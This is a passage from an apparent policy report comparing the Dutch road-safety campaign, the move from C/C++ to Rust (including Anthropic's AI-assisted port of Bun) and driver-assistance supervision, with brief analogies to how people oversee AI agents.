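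The largest change came later, after progress in reducing road deaths slowed in the 1980s and the national government set a target of halving them by 2010. Under a policy called Sustainable Safety, it sorted roads into types, each with its own design and speed limit. Between 1998 and 2008, the share of city roads with a limit of 30 kilometres per hour (about 19 miles per hour) rose from 15 to 70 per cent. This limit was lower than the cap Cincinnati had rejected, but the Dutch introduced it street by street over three decades, so drivers never had to accept it on every road at once.

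### American and Dutch death rates

Evans (2014), in *Traffic Fatality Reductions*, compares 26 countries by how far annual road deaths have fallen from their peak, a measure that needs no estimates of how much people travel. The United States and the Netherlands both peaked in 1972. By 2011 American deaths had fallen by 41 per cent, from 54,589 to 32,367, and Dutch deaths by 81 per cent, from 3,506 to 661. The Dutch figure for 1972 allows for deaths that the police missed. If American deaths had fallen by the same percentage as Dutch deaths, about 22,000 fewer people would have died on US roads in 2011.

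| Road deaths | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100,000 people, 1972 | 26 | 26 |
| Per 100,000 people, 2011 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Per 100,000 people, 2022 | 12.8 | 4.2 |
| Average yearly fall in deaths per kilometre after 1970 | 3.5% | about 6% |

Most of the per-person figures are national counts divided by population. The Dutch rate was again 4.2 deaths per 100,000 people in 2025, when 759 people died, according to Statistics Netherlands' *More road traffic deaths in 2025*. Asterisk and Streetsblog USA both report that the Dutch death rate in the 1970s was 15 to 20 per cent higher than the American one. Per person, the two countries' rates were the same in 1972. The Dutch rate may have been higher per vehicle or per kilometre, as Evans finds that no country then did better than the United States on those measures.

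The figures per kilometre are rougher. The American figure covers all road deaths up to 2011, when the rate had dropped from 29.6 to 6.8 per billion kilometres driven. The Dutch figure comes from *De top bedwongen* (2007), a history by the road-safety institute SWOV, and covers only deaths of people in or on motor vehicles, up to 2005. Even so, the order of the two countries reversed. By 2011 the United States ranked 13th of the 19 countries with data on deaths per distance, behind the Netherlands.

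The gap is widest for people outside cars. *The Growing Gap in Pedestrian and Cyclist Fatality Rates* (Buehler and Pucher, 2021) compares the United States with the Netherlands, Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom. Between 1990 and 2018, pedestrian deaths per person fell by 23 per cent in the United States and by 66 to 80 per cent in the other four. In 2018 Americans were 5 to 10 times as likely as people in those countries to die per kilometre walked, and 4 to 7 times as likely per kilometre cycled. The American rates were rising from 2010.

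### How much of the gap street design explains

Much of the early Dutch improvement had little to do with street design. Annual road deaths fell by 1,267 between 1972 and 1980. Wesemann estimates that compulsory seat belts, from June 1975, saved 400 to 500 lives a year, and compulsory helmets for moped riders another 200 to 300. Together these equal about half to three-fifths of the fall, though the share is approximate because growing traffic would otherwise have pushed deaths up. The oil crisis, a stricter drink-driving law and a decline in moped riding also helped. Wesemann had no explanation for the continued fall in pedestrian deaths in 1976 and 1977, when total deaths rose slightly. The new residential streets may be part of the explanation, but there were still few of them.

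Other countries did about as well as the Dutch. In Evans's data, deaths fell from their peak by 83 per cent in Austria, 82 per cent in Denmark, 81 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, and 78 per cent in France and Spain. Denmark and Germany also invested in walking and cycling, but Spain and France followed the Dutch approach less obviously. Comparing only the Netherlands and the United States therefore makes the Dutch campaign look more decisive than it was, because the United States is the exception. Robertson (2014), in *Science and Public Health Principles Used to Reduce Road Deaths*, objected that Evans had not adjusted for changes in risk factors in each country. The same objection applies to crediting the whole Dutch decline to street design.

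Seat belts probably account for a good part of the gap in the early 1980s, because the Dutch had to wear them nearly a decade before any American state required them. They explain less of it now that most Americans wear them too.

Driving distance matters more today. Americans drive roughly twice as far per person as the Dutch, so a threefold gap in deaths per person shrinks to about one and a half times per kilometre driven. Distance depends partly on street design, since a family whose children can cycle to school makes fewer car trips, and partly on things the campaign did not create, such as compact towns. A fall in driving cannot explain why Dutch deaths came down, because the Dutch kept buying cars. The US National Academies reached the same conclusion about a group of comparison countries, where deaths fell because each kilometre became safer, not because people used the roads less.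 In 1972 the Dutch had the same death rate per person as Americans but drove much less, so each kilometre was more dangerous in the Netherlands, and part of the later fall was catching up.

The best evidence for street design comes from the years of Sustainable Safety. Between 1998 and 2008 the Dutch road death rate fell by 5.3 per cent a year, against 1.8 per cent in the previous ten years. But SWOV notes that special police teams stepped up enforcement on speed, alcohol and seat belts in the late 1990s, and cars were improving too. Deaths also fell quickly in countries that did not remake their streets on this scale. From 2002 to 2011 they fell by 45 per cent in Great Britain and 48 per cent in France, against 38 per cent in the Netherlands.

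The effect on people outside cars is easier to believe. SWOV finds that pedestrians' risk fell by about 10 per cent a year after 1970, much faster than the risk to people in cars. According to Statistics Netherlands (2005), 36 children under 15 died on Dutch roads in 2004, about nine-tenths fewer than in 1971. Total road deaths fell by about three-quarters over the same period. Some of the fall in child deaths may reflect parents keeping their children indoors, and 2004 was an unusually good year.

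These gains cannot account for most of the gap between the two countries. The United States had about 2.3 pedestrian deaths per 100,000 people in 2022, and preventing all of them would have closed only about a quarter of the gap with the Netherlands. Most of the rest comes from deaths of people in or on motor vehicles. Lower speeds protect them too, but so do seat belts, enforcement and shorter journeys.

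### Where the Dutch restricted the car

The Dutch campaign restricted the space given to the dominant design, the car, but did not replace it. Car ownership kept growing, and when Evans wrote, drivers could do 130 kilometres per hour on the motorways. Under Sustainable Safety, cars kept the through roads but had to slow down on most residential streets. Bicycles took up some of the space. That was much easier than introducing a new vehicle, because cycling had declined but never disappeared, and many people still knew how to ride.

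An equivalent rule for AI agents would bar them from certain work, such as payroll or medical records, and leave them unrestricted elsewhere. It would work best where staff could still do the restricted work themselves, with tools designed to help them.

More cycling also brought more cycling deaths. Between 2000 and 2025 annual deaths in passenger cars fell from 543 to 228, while cyclist deaths rose from 233 to 281. At least 41 per cent of the cyclists who died in 2025 were on electric bicycles. From 2021 to 2025, 31 per cent of cyclist deaths resulted from a fall or similar accident that involved no other road user and no fixed object. Total road deaths rose by a third between 2013 and 2025.

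By then the movement had largely become part of the system it set out to change. Activists from the Cyclists' Union took jobs in the transport ministry, and Stop de Kindermoord merged into a mainstream safety group that focused on how road users behave. The Netherlands has never required cyclists to wear helmets, because the evidence suggested that a requirement would discourage cycling. The government's *Meerjarenplan Fietsveiligheid*, a long-term cycling safety plan, now aims to persuade cyclists to wear helmets voluntarily.

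## Unsafe programming languages: hardening C and C++ or moving to Rust

Software engineers have begun to replace C and C++ piecemeal. Most operating systems, browsers and device firmware are built on these older languages, which permit memory errors that cause a large share of serious security flaws. Some engineers add protections to C and C++, while others write new code in Rust, which prevents most of these errors. Google has done both in Android and has published the results.

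### Two memory errors

Suppose a clinic's program sets aside room for a 20-character surname, and a receptionist types 26 characters. A simple copying routine in C writes all of them, and the extra characters overwrite whatever the program stores next in memory, perhaps the patient's dose. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The program may keep running with no sign of the error.

In the second kind of error, use-after-free, the program closes a patient's record and releases the memory, but another part of the program keeps the old address. The system reuses the space for a different patient, and the next update through the old address changes the wrong record. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a use-after-free error in the mail server Exim that scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

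C permits both errors because a C program refers to memory by its address. The address doesn't show how much memory is available there or whether the program has already released it, so the programmer has to keep track of both. This makes C fast and gives close control of hardware. C++ offers safer alternatives but still allows the old methods. *Secure by Design* (2024), a Google paper, dates the first report of these memory errors to 1972. Such errors account for about 70 per cent of severe vulnerabilities in code written in languages that permit them, according to Google engineers cited in TechRadar's *Google says it has made big steps in improving memory safety*.

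### Why C and C++ are hard to leave

Companies have vast amounts of working C and C++, staff who know those languages, and tools to test the code. Rewriting this code by hand usually takes longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that also have to be translated.

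Phone modem firmware is an extreme case. Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that vendors have built it up over decades and treat much of it as a trade secret. It must also respond in real time. Languages such as Python prevent memory errors with a garbage collector, which finds and releases unused memory while the program runs, but a modem cannot tolerate the delays this causes.

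### Hardening C and C++

A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, can add checks to the finished program. One common check places a known value beside a buffer and stops the program if that value has changed. It catches many overflows after they happen, but misses those that leave the value intact.

Heavier checks slow a program too much for everyday use, so engineers run them in testing. They often combine them with fuzzing, which feeds the program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Google (2024) reports that its fuzzing service for open-source software has helped find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects. But fuzzing finds only the errors its inputs trigger.

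Randomised memory layout puts the parts of a program at different addresses each time it starts, so an attacker can't rely on knowing where anything is. The memory error remains in the code, and the protection weakens if the program reveals an address.

Hardware memory tagging goes further by giving each block of memory a secret tag, which any request to use the block must carry. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow into the next block produces a mismatch, and the system can stop the program. When the system reuses a released block, it changes the tag, which catches use-after-free errors in the same way.

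Apple announced the most ambitious version, *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, in September 2025. It combines tagging with software that separates different types of data. It is on by default in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, where it covers the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes. Google had offered tagging the year before, but only to at-risk users who opted in. Apple's version took five years to develop and needs dedicated space on the chip, so older iPhones get only the software part.

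Apple's attack team tried to rebuild earlier real attacks to work against the new system and failed. Apple acknowledged that the system doesn't stop some errors, such as an overflow that stays inside one block of memory. In May 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif reported the first public attack on the core of macOS that worked on Apple's M5 chip with the protection switched on, according to *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*. An AI model, Mythos Preview, helped them find the errors. The attack required an ordinary user's access to the machine, and Apple had promised only to make attacks much harder. The result therefore doesn't show that the protection is useless, but it does show that errors left in the code can still matter.

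### How Rust prevents the errors and fits beside C

In Rust, each piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory automatically when that owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler rejects the program if a borrowed reference could outlast the data. The compiler would therefore reject the clinic's use-after-free error. Rust also tracks each buffer's size. If the compiler can't tell in advance that an access will stay inside the buffer, the program checks as it runs and, if the access would fall outside, stops before it overwrites the dose.

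Rust needs no garbage collector, so it suits the same jobs as C. Rust and C can also call each other's functions, so a team can put one Rust component into a large C program and leave the rest unchanged. In Geels and Turnheim's terms, this replaces some components of a system and keeps most of the links between them.

For example, Google added a Rust component to the Pixel 10 modem's firmware instead of rewriting it. The component reads DNS messages, which are used to look up the addresses of domain names. The code that reads these messages was one of the most exposed parts of the firmware because they come from outside and are complicated to read. The Rust component takes up about 371 kilobytes in firmware of tens of megabytes.

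Google now treats easy interoperability between Rust and C++ as a main goal and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million towards it in 2024. For AI agents, the equivalent would be augmentation tools that use the same files and systems as the agents, so that a company could move its tasks from the agents to the tools one kind at a time.

### Android from 2019 to 2025

Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, at first mainly Java and Kotlin. Google announced Rust support in 2021, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026). The table draws on Google's posts of 2024 and 2025 and on Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024).

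| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-error vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2020 and 2021 | above 70% | falling |
| 2022 | below 70% | falling |
| 2023 | still falling | slightly more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected in September) |
| 2025 | below 20% | – |

The 2024 projection was based on 27 cases by September, and The Hacker News (2025) later gave the year's total as fewer than 50. The number of memory errors matters more than their share of all vulnerabilities, because the share can fall when other kinds of flaw increase. Other kinds do seem to have increased, as the figures imply about 70 in 2019 and over 100 in 2024. Even so, the number of memory errors fell by about four-fifths.

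Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that Google had found one memory error in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust figure rests on a single error in fairly new code, and more may be found. But even if the Rust code held a hundred undiscovered errors, its error density would be only about a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.

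Work in Rust also went faster. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes at about a quarter of the C++ rate. Many of the same people write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. The work was not randomly assigned, though, and some of the C++ changes may have been harder because they altered old, tangled code.

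### Why new code matters most

C and C++ still made up most of Android's code in 2024, and developers were still adding C++. Memory errors fell anyway because they are concentrated in new or recently changed code. People find and fix these errors over time, so code that is otherwise unchanged gets safer with age.

Suppose developers add 100 memory errors a year to a program, and each lasts 2.5 years on average before somebody fixes it. The program will settle at about 250 errors, when fixes match new errors. If the developers then write all new code in Rust without rewriting the old code, and new errors stop completely, about 168 will remain after one year, 92 after two and a half years and 34 after five.

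In a post on Android, Google (2024) simulates a more realistic case, in which the code doubles in size every six years and the move to safe languages takes ten years. The number of memory errors falls sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code has grown. Google estimates that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A team that started by rewriting its oldest code would therefore spend most of its effort on the least dangerous code.

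Android improved faster than the simulation predicted, and Google suggests that its parallel work on hardening C and C++ may be the reason. The figures therefore reflect both strategies together, and no comparable version of Android used only one.

### Objections to Rust

Training programmers in Rust and connecting it to existing C and C++ code cost money. Vander Stoep replies that Rust now saves more work than it adds. Those savings may take time to appear, since he attributes a large improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024 to the Android team's growing experience with Rust. A smaller team that has to learn the language while meeting deadlines may not see a gain for a year or more.

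A more technical objection is that Rust allows "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer is responsible for some operations the compiler can't check, such as calls to C code. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust is in these blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, Android's Rust would contain about 200 memory errors, but Google had found one. That error was in unsafe code in a component that decodes images, and Google fixed it before release. Android's hardened memory allocator, an example of shaping from inside, would also have kept attackers from exploiting it.

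Old code remains a weakness. Cybernews' *Google patches massive Android flaw* (2026) reports that the worst of the 216 flaws in Google's November 2026 update was a buffer overflow in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice. The update will not reach the 43.6 per cent of active Android devices that run versions Google no longer supports. Google's figures cover only its own code and open-source code in the Android platform, so they probably miss many flaws in suppliers' software. Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack* (2026) describes a memory error that affected more than 200 Qualcomm chipsets.

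But old C can be very safe if people keep checking it. When Anthropic's Mythos model searched the code of curl, a data-transfer tool with an estimated 20 billion installations, it found one new vulnerability, and the maintainers rated it as not particularly dangerous.

Some developers dislike Rust or resent pressure to adopt it. In *AI and Rust triggers*, on a FreeBSD forum, cracauer@ joked that one Rust rewrite would provoke most people there. Google's engineers said in a 2022 survey that Rust was easier to review and more likely to be correct, but their employer had already chosen it. Interoperability helps because maintainers of the old code can keep using C while others write new components in Rust.

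### AI translation and the Bun port

Until recently, moving a large existing program to another language was rarely worth the effort. Coding agents may be changing that. One example is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner.

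Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how Zig patterns should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, with one copy writing each change and two others checking it for mistakes. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors before turning to failed tests. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they could check both versions. The Rust version passed them all on six platforms before Sumner adopted it.

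The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year and could have fixed nothing else in that time. He says they would never have done it. In the lock-in model described earlier, a rival's backers had to pay more as the dominant design's lead grew. AI translation lowers that cost, at least for a program with thorough tests.

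The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team fixed. One of them exposed an old mistake about the length of a list. The Rust version stopped where Bun's usual Zig build would have written past the end of the list.

*ORBIT* (2026), a research system for translating C to Rust, reports less favourable results. All its translations compiled, but test success was 91.7 per cent, so code that compiles can still behave wrongly.

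AI can also make it easier to keep using C. In *SafeJIT* (2026), one researcher used AI agents to prove mathematically that a small JavaScript engine never reaches an undefined state, whatever input it receives. The proof took four weeks and is 75 times the size of the code.

### Independent checks on the port

Prisma, a company that hosts applications on Bun, tested Bun's Rust version against failures it had met in production. In one test, the old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Database connections that used to stay stuck after a pause now recovered. These outside results are useful, but they concern reliability rather than memory safety. Rust does not count a program's failure to release memory as unsafe.

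The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code. This confirmed that the new version was already running on customers' machines, but not that it was safe.

The check most relevant to memory safety was less favourable. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises an outside report from May that a function marked as safe could leave a reference to memory that was no longer valid. Other programmers rely on that marking, so such an error defeats its purpose. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the port, acknowledged errors in some functions marked as safe. It counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that developers could remove about 9,300. In July Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of the "unsafe" keyword, so most of that work apparently remained. Anyone can repeat the count with the command Bun published,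 but the 11 rounds of security review after the port used Anthropic's own tool.

Bun now runs the checker Miri on a growing part of its code. The Rust Project warns that Miri can detect errors only in the particular runs it checks, so a clean result does not prove the code safe. Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August 2026, so outsiders have had little time to find errors in it. None of these checks compares how often memory errors occur in the Rust and Zig versions, the kind of comparison Google made for Android.

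## Driver assistance: supervising the automation or assisting the driver

Rust prevents most memory errors even when the programmer isn't paying attention, but many new cars depend heavily on the driver's attention, because their software steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch for its mistakes. In other cars, a person drives and the software intervenes only in an emergency, and a few cars drive with nobody watching. Researchers can compare how often each kind crashes to see how much a human supervisor adds to safety.

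### Who notices the stopped lorry

Under partial automation, a car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead and steers to stay in its lane, but the driver must watch the road throughout. If the car is travelling at 65 miles per hour and the software misses a lorry stopped in its lane, the driver has to prevent the crash. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that can drive itself anywhere.

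Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles. The driver does all the driving, and if she doesn't react to the lorry, the car warns her and then brakes.

The Toyota Research Institute, under the roboticist Gill Pratt, has pursued a more ambitious version of this idea. Toyota uses "Chauffeur" for a car that does all the driving and "Guardian" for a system in which a person always drives and the software corrects her when it predicts a crash. Guardian is a form of augmentation because the software makes up for the driver's lapses, whereas partial automation relies on the driver to catch the software's mistakes.

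Waymo's robotaxis have no driver. They are Level 4 vehicles, which do all the driving in certain places and conditions, so nobody in the car has to watch for hazards. Remote staff can assist a Waymo car, but it does not rely on them to watch the road.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Designers of industrial plants have often automated what they could and left a person to deal with abnormal conditions. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this could make the problems with human operators worse, because people are bad at both waiting for rare faults and taking over when one occurs.

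Lisanne Bainbridge wrote, in a passage quoted in The Morning Paper's *Ironies of automation* (2020), that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Her evidence came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 per cent in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. They still caught nearly three-quarters, so "cannot" is too strong, but a driver who missed a quarter of a car's dangerous mistakes would be a poor safeguard.

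Taking over is hard because it requires knowing what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who run a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone may have two or three seconds to do the same. People also learn a system by using it and seeing the results, so a supervisor who rarely intervenes gets little practice.

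Automation complacency makes supervision harder, because people check a system less carefully once it has worked well for a while, even if they know it can fail. Trent Victor, then at Volvo, and colleagues tested this on a track in a 2018 study. Drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, and then the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, a guide for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites this study among the evidence that over-trust can stop people from intervening even when they see a hazard.

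IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports similar results from ordinary roads, in a month-long study of drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist. They were much more likely to check their phones or eat with the system on than when driving unaided. Some learned to do so while still satisfying the system's attention checks.

### Tesla's recall and the inquiry into it

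For years Tesla checked drivers' attention mainly by sensing the force of their hands on the steering wheel, a test that some drivers found easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). In 2016 a driver died when his Model S went under the trailer of a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA investigated and closed the case without seeking a recall. It opened a new investigation in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. That investigation focused on 322 crashes involving Autopilot. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal ones, Teslarati reports.

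Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023. NHTSA quotes the company's acknowledgement that the prominence and scope of Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with more warnings and extra checks, for instance when a driver used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would temporarily lose the feature.

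The update reached nearly every car. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles as remedied, or 98.8 per cent. Physical equipment spreads far more slowly. Electronic stability control first appeared in American cars in the 1995 model year and did not become standard on all new ones until 2017.

The update's effectiveness is much less certain. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation, published its findings in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), and opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. At least 20 cars with the update had already crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and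 could reverse it, according to Auto Dealer Today.

Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed, since attentive drivers crash too. The camera test is stronger evidence, because it suggests that a driver could undo part of the improvement with a piece of tape. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by October 2026.

China's market regulator has since concluded that sensing hands on the wheel cannot reliably show whether a driver is watching the road. Tesla is therefore recalling 2.74 million Chinese-built cars to add cabin-camera monitoring, according to Gulf News' *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*. Some Chinese drivers had already placed plastic doll heads near the mirror to fool such cameras.

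In the United States, NBC News found dozens of videos of drivers who seemed to be asleep in moving Teslas, and a congressman asked the Transportation Secretary to act. Some owners had covered the camera with a folded banknote, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report. Some people will get around a check they find annoying, as happened with the seat-belt interlock.

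NHTSA is separately investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also needs supervision, in 3.2 million cars. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The case concerns nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal. It is mainly about what the software can detect, but a partly automated car relies on its driver to notice what the software misses.

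### How well other carmakers monitor drivers

Tesla's safeguards were weak, but so were most of its competitors'. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 14 systems from nine manufacturers, one as acceptable, two as marginal and 11 as poor. Both Tesla systems were rated poor, though IIHS tested software from before the recall.

Engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, and had drivers look down or hold a foam block the size of a phone. To pass, a system had to start visual and audible warnings, or a similar pair of alerts, within 10 seconds after the driver stopped paying attention, and begin slowing the car within 35 seconds if the driver did not respond. These limits are fairly generous, since a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 290 metres in 10 seconds and about a kilometre in 35.

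In IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, systems did worse at detecting inattention than at responding to it. No system earned a good score for driver monitoring, and eight were rated poor, while four earned a good score for attention reminders. These are tests of design, so they don't measure how many crashes a better score prevents.

Some cars instead keep the driver involved by letting them make small steering corrections without switching off lane centring. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a study in which drivers of these cars were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Their answers may differ from what they do in traffic.

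### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Most cars with partial automation also have automatic emergency braking, so researchers have to separate their effects. IIHS (2024) examined insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019. Cars with collision warning and automatic braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. Many of these claims are for low-speed bumps in places where drivers rarely use the system, which could hide a benefit on faster roads.

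*Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore looked at police reports of the crashes that partial automation might prevent, separated by type of road. The table shows how much lower the crash rates were for Rogues with ProPILOT. For rear-end crashes, the comparison is with Rogues that had only automatic braking, and for lane departure crashes, it is with Rogues that had only lane departure prevention.

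| Type of crash | Limited-access highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |

These figures are weaker evidence for ProPILOT than they appear. The system is meant for highways and does little on slow roads, yet the gap was wider there, so the cars or their drivers must have differed in some other way. Headlights are a likely candidate, because cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones, and the difference in lane departure crashes on highways grew to 43 per cent in the dark. Partial automation made no significant difference to lane departure crashes in BMW cars.

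Neither dataset recorded whether the system was on at the time of the crash. The newest car in the study was a 2019 model, so newer systems could be better. In 2024, IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows, a convenience with no effect on safety. By July 2026 he thought it could have a safety benefit, according to WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026). He still worried that it would encourage distraction. Even if automation prevented every crash on interstate highways, American road deaths would fall by only 17 per cent, Mueller reports.

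### Automatic braking

The evidence for automatic braking is much stronger. In an IIHS study that Mueller summarises, cars with only a collision warning had 27 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than the same models without one, and cars that also braked by themselves had 50 per cent fewer. The warning relied on the driver to respond, and adding automatic braking nearly doubled the reduction in crashes.

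Drivers also tend to leave automatic braking on. At dealerships in 2023, researchers found it active in 93 per cent of the vehicles that had it. Among vehicles with a lane departure warning but no steering correction, the warning was active in 57 per cent. Automatic braking acts only when a crash is close, so careful drivers have little reason to switch it off.

These estimates compare cars that have the feature with cars that lack it, and people who choose a safer car may drive more carefully. But insurance claims and police reports both show a benefit, as do studies outside the United States. The effect on pedestrian crashes is smaller, with a 27 per cent reduction for systems that recognise pedestrians, and older versions worked poorly in the dark.

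The feature spread through ratings and a voluntary agreement. Twenty carmakers, with 99 per cent of American sales, promised IIHS and NHTSA to make it standard. By 2023 each had fitted it to at least 95 per cent of its new vehicles up to 8,500 pounds. In 2024 NHTSA adopted a stricter rule for nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, effective September 2029. These vehicles will have to brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 miles per hour and for pedestrians at up to 45, in daylight and darkness. The agency is seeking to delay the deadline to 2031.

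### Waymo's crash record

Crash records for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because robotaxi companies have had to report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. For *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes of driverless and test vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 159 might qualify, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. They compared these with police-reported crashes on the same kinds of road in the same cities.

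| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo crashes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 31 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 6 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 2 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 64 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, and the Austin figure is based on two crashes. Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice in about 50 million miles, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers.

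Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, but that comparison slightly favours Waymo, because 31 of the 64 cars were empty and had nobody inside to hurt. Human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the same distance, so Waymo's record of none could easily be luck.

Waymo has published newer figures for five cities, covering more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. On its data page, Waymo puts the reduction in these more serious crashes at 55, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo chose the methods and supplied the mileage, but its estimate for injury crashes is almost the same as the IIHS's.

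Waymo's cars drive on roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not carry over to new places. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, which fairly reflects current traffic, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Harkey accepted that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but said current data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

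### What a supervisor would have to achieve

The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study had one police-reported crash about every 250,000 miles. If a partly automated car made a mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause such a crash, its driver would have to catch 24 of every 25 mistakes to match people driving unaided. If engineers halved the number of mistakes, catching 23 of every 25 would be enough, but the driver would see half as many and might be less ready for each. The real risk is lower, because drivers use partial automation only some of the time and automatic braking catches some of the mistakes they miss. That may be why studies have found no clear increase in crashes. But the measured safety gains come mostly from features that need little from the driver and from driverless cars.

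*AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software blogger, applies Bainbridge's paper to office workers who monitor AI agents. The comparison is useful, but some differences between office work and driving make supervision easier and others make it harder. An agent can usually stop and wait, which a car at 65 miles per hour cannot do safely. A person can therefore review an agent's work at a chosen moment instead of watching all of it, although frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. Offices can also restore a deleted file from a saved state.

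Mistakes are harder to see in an office than on the road, however. A driver who looks up can recognise a stopped lorry, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet looks like a right one. This also makes it harder to build a Guardian for office work. Software could block a few office disasters that are as easy to define as a collision, such as deleting a company's main database, but most bad decisions in a contract or a program are harder to define.

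Agents also have no record comparable to Waymo's. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public only in 2020, in one city. Companies sell agents to thousands of firms at once for open-ended work, and nobody collects standard reports of the agents' errors or the number of tasks they attempt. Without both, a company cannot tell whether its agents make fewer serious mistakes than its staff, or whether human supervision makes any difference.

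## Permission prompts in coding agents

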